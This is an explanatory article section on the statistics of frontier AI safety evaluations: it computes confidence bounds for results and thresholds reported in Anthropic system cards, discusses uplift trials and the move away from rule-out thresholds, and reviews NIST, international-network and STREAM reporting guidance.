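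### Published scores with their bounds

Developers publish safety results in system cards, which describe a model and its tests. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 states numeric thresholds for many tests. Some are "rule-out" thresholds, meaning a score below them counts as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes some of the same tests.

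The table gives one-sided 95% upper bounds where the cards report enough to calculate them. The bounds treat each task, pathogen or person as an independent draw from a wider population.

| Test | Items | Result | Threshold | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, Opus 4.5 | 45 | 21 solved (46.7%) | 50% | 59.9% |
| DNA screening, Opus 4.5 | 10 | 0 passed | 1 pathogen | 25.9% |
| DNA screening, Mythos 5.1 | 10 | 1 passed | all 10 pathogens | 39.4% |
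| Virology questions, Opus 4.5 | not stated | 47.7% | 22.1% | – |
| AI research tasks, Opus 4.5 | not stated | 60.4% | 60% | – |
| Staff survey, Opus 4.5 | 18 | 0 said yes | half | 15.3% |

**Software tasks.** SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming bugs. The 45 tasks are its valid problems that would take a software engineer more than an hour. Anthropic set the threshold at a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials, and reported that Opus 4.5 scored just below it.

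The model solved 21 of 45 tasks (46.7%), which is below 50%, but a model that solves exactly half of all such tasks would solve 21 or fewer in 38% of tests. For a rate below 50% to be certified, the model could solve at most 16 of the 45 tasks. At the observed rate, certification would take about 640 independent tasks.

Repeating the same 45 tasks supports a claim only about those tasks. If 21 is the average over ten trials, the upper bound on the model's pass rate on them is at most about 50.5%. That bound would be lower if some tasks were much harder than others, so the model may well be below 50% on this set. The result doesn't establish whether the model can reliably do most tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours, which is what the threshold was meant to show.

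**DNA screening.** SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, created this test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus and evade DNA manufacturers' screening. Opus 4.5 did not manage both for any of ten pathogens. Anthropic reports only that none of the tested models succeeded. The data support no stronger claim, because a model that could succeed for a quarter of all similar pathogens would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. By comparison, seven of the eight suites in Kaur's audit, covered in "Thresholds close to zero and results with no passes", are large enough to certify a rate below 1%.

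The threshold for Opus 4.5 required a model to succeed for at least one pathogen and evade multiple screening methods. The threshold then changed, and for Mythos 5.1 even the "low concern" level requires success for all ten pathogens on at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen. This result is far below the new level but might have reached the old one, depending on how many methods the design evaded.

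A confidence bound cannot correct for a changed threshold or an inaccurate grader. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject valid designs and accept ones that would not produce a working virus, and it plans to retire the test.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which combines text and images, Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, while experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic counted the threshold as reached. Anthropic's description of the test doesn't give the number of questions, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Even on a test of 21 questions, a model with a true score of 22.1% would get 10 or more right less than 1% of the time.

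For its automated biology tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from several snapshots of the model. This is cautious when ruling a capability out, but less so when showing that a model exceeds a threshold. Here the gap between the score and the threshold is too large for the choice to matter.

A change in test software can reverse the order of two models with close scores. When Anthropic updated the software for this test, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%. A confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of questions does not cover this kind of change.

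**AI research tasks.** Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a suite of research tasks with a rule-out threshold of 0.6, and Anthropic accepted that the score no longer ruled out the capability. A score of 0.596 would have supported almost the same conclusion, because a margin of 0.004 is too small to show whether the true score is above or below the threshold. If the suite had 20 independent, equally weighted tasks, Hoeffding's inequality would require a score of about 33% or lower to certify that the true score is below 60%.

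**Staff survey.** Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, mostly recruited from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. One condition for ruling out the capability was that fewer than half believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job. None of the 18 did, and the upper bound of 15.3% is well below half.

This is statistically the strongest rule-out in the table, and the survey supports a stronger claim than its threshold required. But the bound concerns what similar employees would say, and the participants were not a random sample. Two of them, with caveats, called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. Surveying more employees would give a more precise estimate of staff opinion but would not show whether that opinion is right.

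### An uplift trial just below its threshold

The closest result in the Opus 4.5 card comes from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. Experts with PhDs wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the score of a control group with only the internet. Anthropic had preregistered a threshold of more than 2 times the control group's score, and it describes the model as below the rule-out threshold.

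The usual bounds for pass rates don't apply to a ratio of two averages, and the published account doesn't report the group sizes or the spread of the scores. If each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% upper bound on the ratio would be about 2.5. With that standard deviation, certifying a ratio below 2 after observing 1.97 would take about 2,900 people per group.

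For any plausible group size, then, the trial can't show that the model is below the threshold. A second registered measure gives somewhat clearer evidence, because protocols written with the model averaged 5.8 critical failures and the level of concern was below 4.5. Anthropic also considers both thresholds highly conservative, since a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. That is a reason to set a higher threshold before the next trial, but it doesn't make this result more precise.

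### What replaced rule-out thresholds

By late 2025, many of these tests were close to saturated: models scored too high for the results to rule anything out. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company still has to decide whether a model has crossed each capability threshold, but it puts less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" tests and more on an overall assessment of risk.

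Anthropic notes that the model saturated many of the most objectively scored tests. The remaining evidence was performance trends, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and reports from internal users, which it calls subjective.

By September, Anthropic was calling its numeric thresholds on biology tests "benchmarks of notable capability". Mythos 5.1 exceeded several of them, scoring 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where the threshold was 0.80. Anthropic now describes automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for a decision. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace world-leading specialists in developing new biological weapons, mainly because expert testers found that the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that only experts would catch.

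Some of the newer tests compare models with people, which adds a second source of uncertainty. In one, a model analyses and designs RNA sequences, and the first benchmark is the 75th percentile of 57 human participants' scores. If those 57 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true 75th percentile would run from roughly the 36th-lowest to the 50th-lowest score. Anthropic ran each model eight times, but eight attempts at one task are a single cluster, so they measure the model's consistency on that task and indicate very little about its performance on others.

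Expert judgement also comes from small samples. If none of the three experts on a panel gives a model the top rating, the upper bound on the share of similar experts who would do so is 63%. A tally of so few ratings is weak evidence, but expert testing can still be more informative than a benchmark because experts can explain why a plan would fail.

More seriously, readers can no longer tell in advance which result would change the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. He agrees that the model did not cross the threshold for new biological weapons, but asks what higher number would have triggered it. Without an answer, readers have no τ to test against and cannot calculate a false certification probability.

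Dropping a saturated threshold is reasonable, because when most models score far above the limit, adding items to the test cannot certify them. But the replacement could still specify in advance a result that would count as exceeding the safety limit, such as a feasibility rating from independent experts.

### Official guidance on reporting

Government guidance covers parts of the calculation. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, it recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims accordingly.

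In a second document, published in February, NIST asks evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It favours generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. These give narrower intervals than simple averages but rely on more assumptions. Because a developer seeking a certificate benefits from a narrow interval, a simple bound that needs fewer assumptions is easier to defend.

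The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from ten members, including the US and the UK, which has its own AI Security Institute. It advises evaluators to:

- use a power analysis to assess whether a test has enough items
- check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample
- record every change to the test procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results

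These are sensible requirements, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover the interpretation of results, so it gives no rule for comparing a score with a threshold. It also excludes red-teaming of safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and uplift studies, which together provide much of the evidence in recent system cards. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on uplift studies, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

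The most detailed checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, comes from outside government. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop this reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it state the number of items and runs, the uncertainty, how automated grading compares with other graders, and which results would rule a capability in or out. They also state what evidence would disprove their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, which can vouch for it publicly.

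A developer could follow this checklist and still leave out something the calculation needs, because no entry asks which items share a source or how often earlier models were tuned on the same items. To redo the calculation, a reader needs:

- the threshold, the false certification probability, and the date on which the developer fixed them
- the population that the items represent, and how the developer selected them
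- the number of items and the number of passes, as whole numbers
- the items that share a source, the number of answers per item, and the passes in each cluster
- the number of models, checkpoints, prompts and settings tested, and how the developer chose the reported one
- any earlier use of the items in training or development, and the rule for ending the test
- the grader's correct and incorrect marks on human-labelled passes and non-passes, and the model that wrote those answers
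- any assumption that links the test to real use, including the number of attempts an attacker can make
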